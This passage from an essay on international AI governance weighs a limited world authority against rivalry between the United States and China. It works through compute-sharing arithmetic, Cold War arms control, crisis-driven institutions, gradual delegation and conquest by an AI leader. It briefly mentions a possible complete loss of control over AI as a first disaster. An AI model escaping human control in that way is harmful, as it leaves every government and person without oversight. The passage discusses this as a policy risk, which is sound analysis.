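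The usual safeguard against abuse of power is to divide it among several institutions. In the 1940s, supporters of a world state proposed many checks and balances, but Deudney writes that none seemed strong enough to rely on. His own solution is to give the union almost no power to abuse. An authority that banned the largest training runs and owned no frontier AI would offer much less power to anyone who seized it than a joint laboratory would. It would also be weaker, because its members would have to enforce the ban.

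His right of withdrawal involves a similar trade-off, since it lets members escape a tyranny but also lets a country leave in order to race. A country leaving a nuclear disarmament agreement would need time to rebuild its weapons, which would give the others some warning, but one leaving an AI agreement might only need to switch its existing chips back to training. The early United States shows the danger of leaving the terms of withdrawal unclear. The Union of 1787 had no monopoly of force over its member states, and when eleven of them tried to secede in 1860 and 1861, the resulting war killed more than 600,000 people.

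A narrow remit is probably the best protection. Inspectors who can enter only large data centres cannot easily censor newspapers or arrest dissidents. But the remit would have to widen if developers could train frontier models on a few chips. Blake and Gilman also allow authority to move upwards when a smaller body cannot cope. If the planetary institution decided when that had happened, it could expand its own powers.

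Local control would protect schools, courts and policing from a distant government. It would do less to limit the power of whoever supervises AI, because a limit on frontier training fails if even one large country can opt out.

### The problem of getting there

Even if both governments accepted these risks, they would have to build the authority while they were still rivals, and for part of that time it would be strong enough to threaten one of them but not the other.

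Suppose, using the UN panel's figures, that the United States has 75 units of AI computing power, China has 15 and everyone else has 10. Each hands over the same percentage to an authority that is meant to become too strong for anyone to defy. At about 13%, the authority has as much as China has left, but it does not match the United States until about 43%. Between those points, it could overpower China but not the United States, and Beijing would reasonably worry that Washington controlled it. The United States could instead first give up four-fifths of its computing power to bring itself level with China, but no American government would do that for a rival it distrusted.

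Neither the United States nor China would give up its nuclear weapons just because an authority had more computing power. To coerce either country by force, the authority would therefore have to survive a confrontation with a nuclear power.

Deudney quotes the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control is "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". Gray's point applies even more strongly to a world authority. Countries that need one do not trust each other enough to create it, and if they did, a treaty would probably be enough. The international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau concluded in the early nuclear age that a world state was necessary but would remain impossible until people felt the kind of loyalty to the world that they feel to their nations.

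The end of the Cold War shows that rivals can sometimes end an arms race. Mikhail Gorbachev came to see nuclear weapons as a threat to all humanity, and Ronald Reagan had long disliked them. Deudney finds strong evidence that such ideas shaped their diplomacy. By Bostrom's figures, the two superpowers had 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the whole world has about 12,000 today. The superpowers made most of these cuts without any authority above them, after the Soviet Union had changed its aims and then collapsed. So deep restraint may not require a world authority, but it may require a change in one of the rivals that nobody can plan.

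### Crisis, delegation or domination

A disaster could create the political will that is missing now. Bostrom thinks that if cheap nuclear weapons destroyed a few cities, people would support measures they would otherwise reject. The Second World War had this effect in Europe, where it led to the Coal and Steel Community. But decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament. So far, the AI incidents of 2026 have led to a reporting channel but no new authority.

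Waiting for a disaster is also a bad plan. Bostrom points out that the last chance to act could come soon after the first clear warning, or even before it. If the first disaster were a complete loss of control, there might be no governments left to respond. A smaller one might lead frightened governments to create an authority with sweeping powers and few safeguards, which would increase the danger of tyranny. The two countries could reduce this danger by drafting the rules before a crisis, while neither knows which of them will be stronger when it comes.

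Gradual delegation gives people time to correct mistakes. The Coal and Steel Community, for example, grew into the European Union over four decades. Deudney also prefers to proceed in steps and suggests that countries without nuclear weapons could start building parts of his system among themselves. But countries tend to delegate the powers that are least dangerous to give up. France still commands its own nuclear weapons after seven decades of European integration.

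Delegation may also be too slow for AI. Blake and Gilman accept that governments are unlikely to create their institutions soon, and even Wendt guesses that the process could take until 2103. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence around 2030 if nobody slows down. Delegation could matter for this race only if an ordinary treaty between the two governments gave it several more years.

Domination by one power could be much faster. In the 1940s the American writer James Burnham proposed that the United States use its nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government. Bostrom does not recommend conquest, but he notes that a superpower strong enough to impose safety measures on everyone would, in theory, meet the need he describes. A country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to impose such measures.

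A country must win the race before it can end it by conquest, which gives both governments more reason to race. Wendt adds that a conqueror who refused to treat the defeated as equals would face continual attempts to break away. Highly capable AI might let the conqueror suppress those attempts, but the result would be the inescapable tyranny that critics of world government fear.
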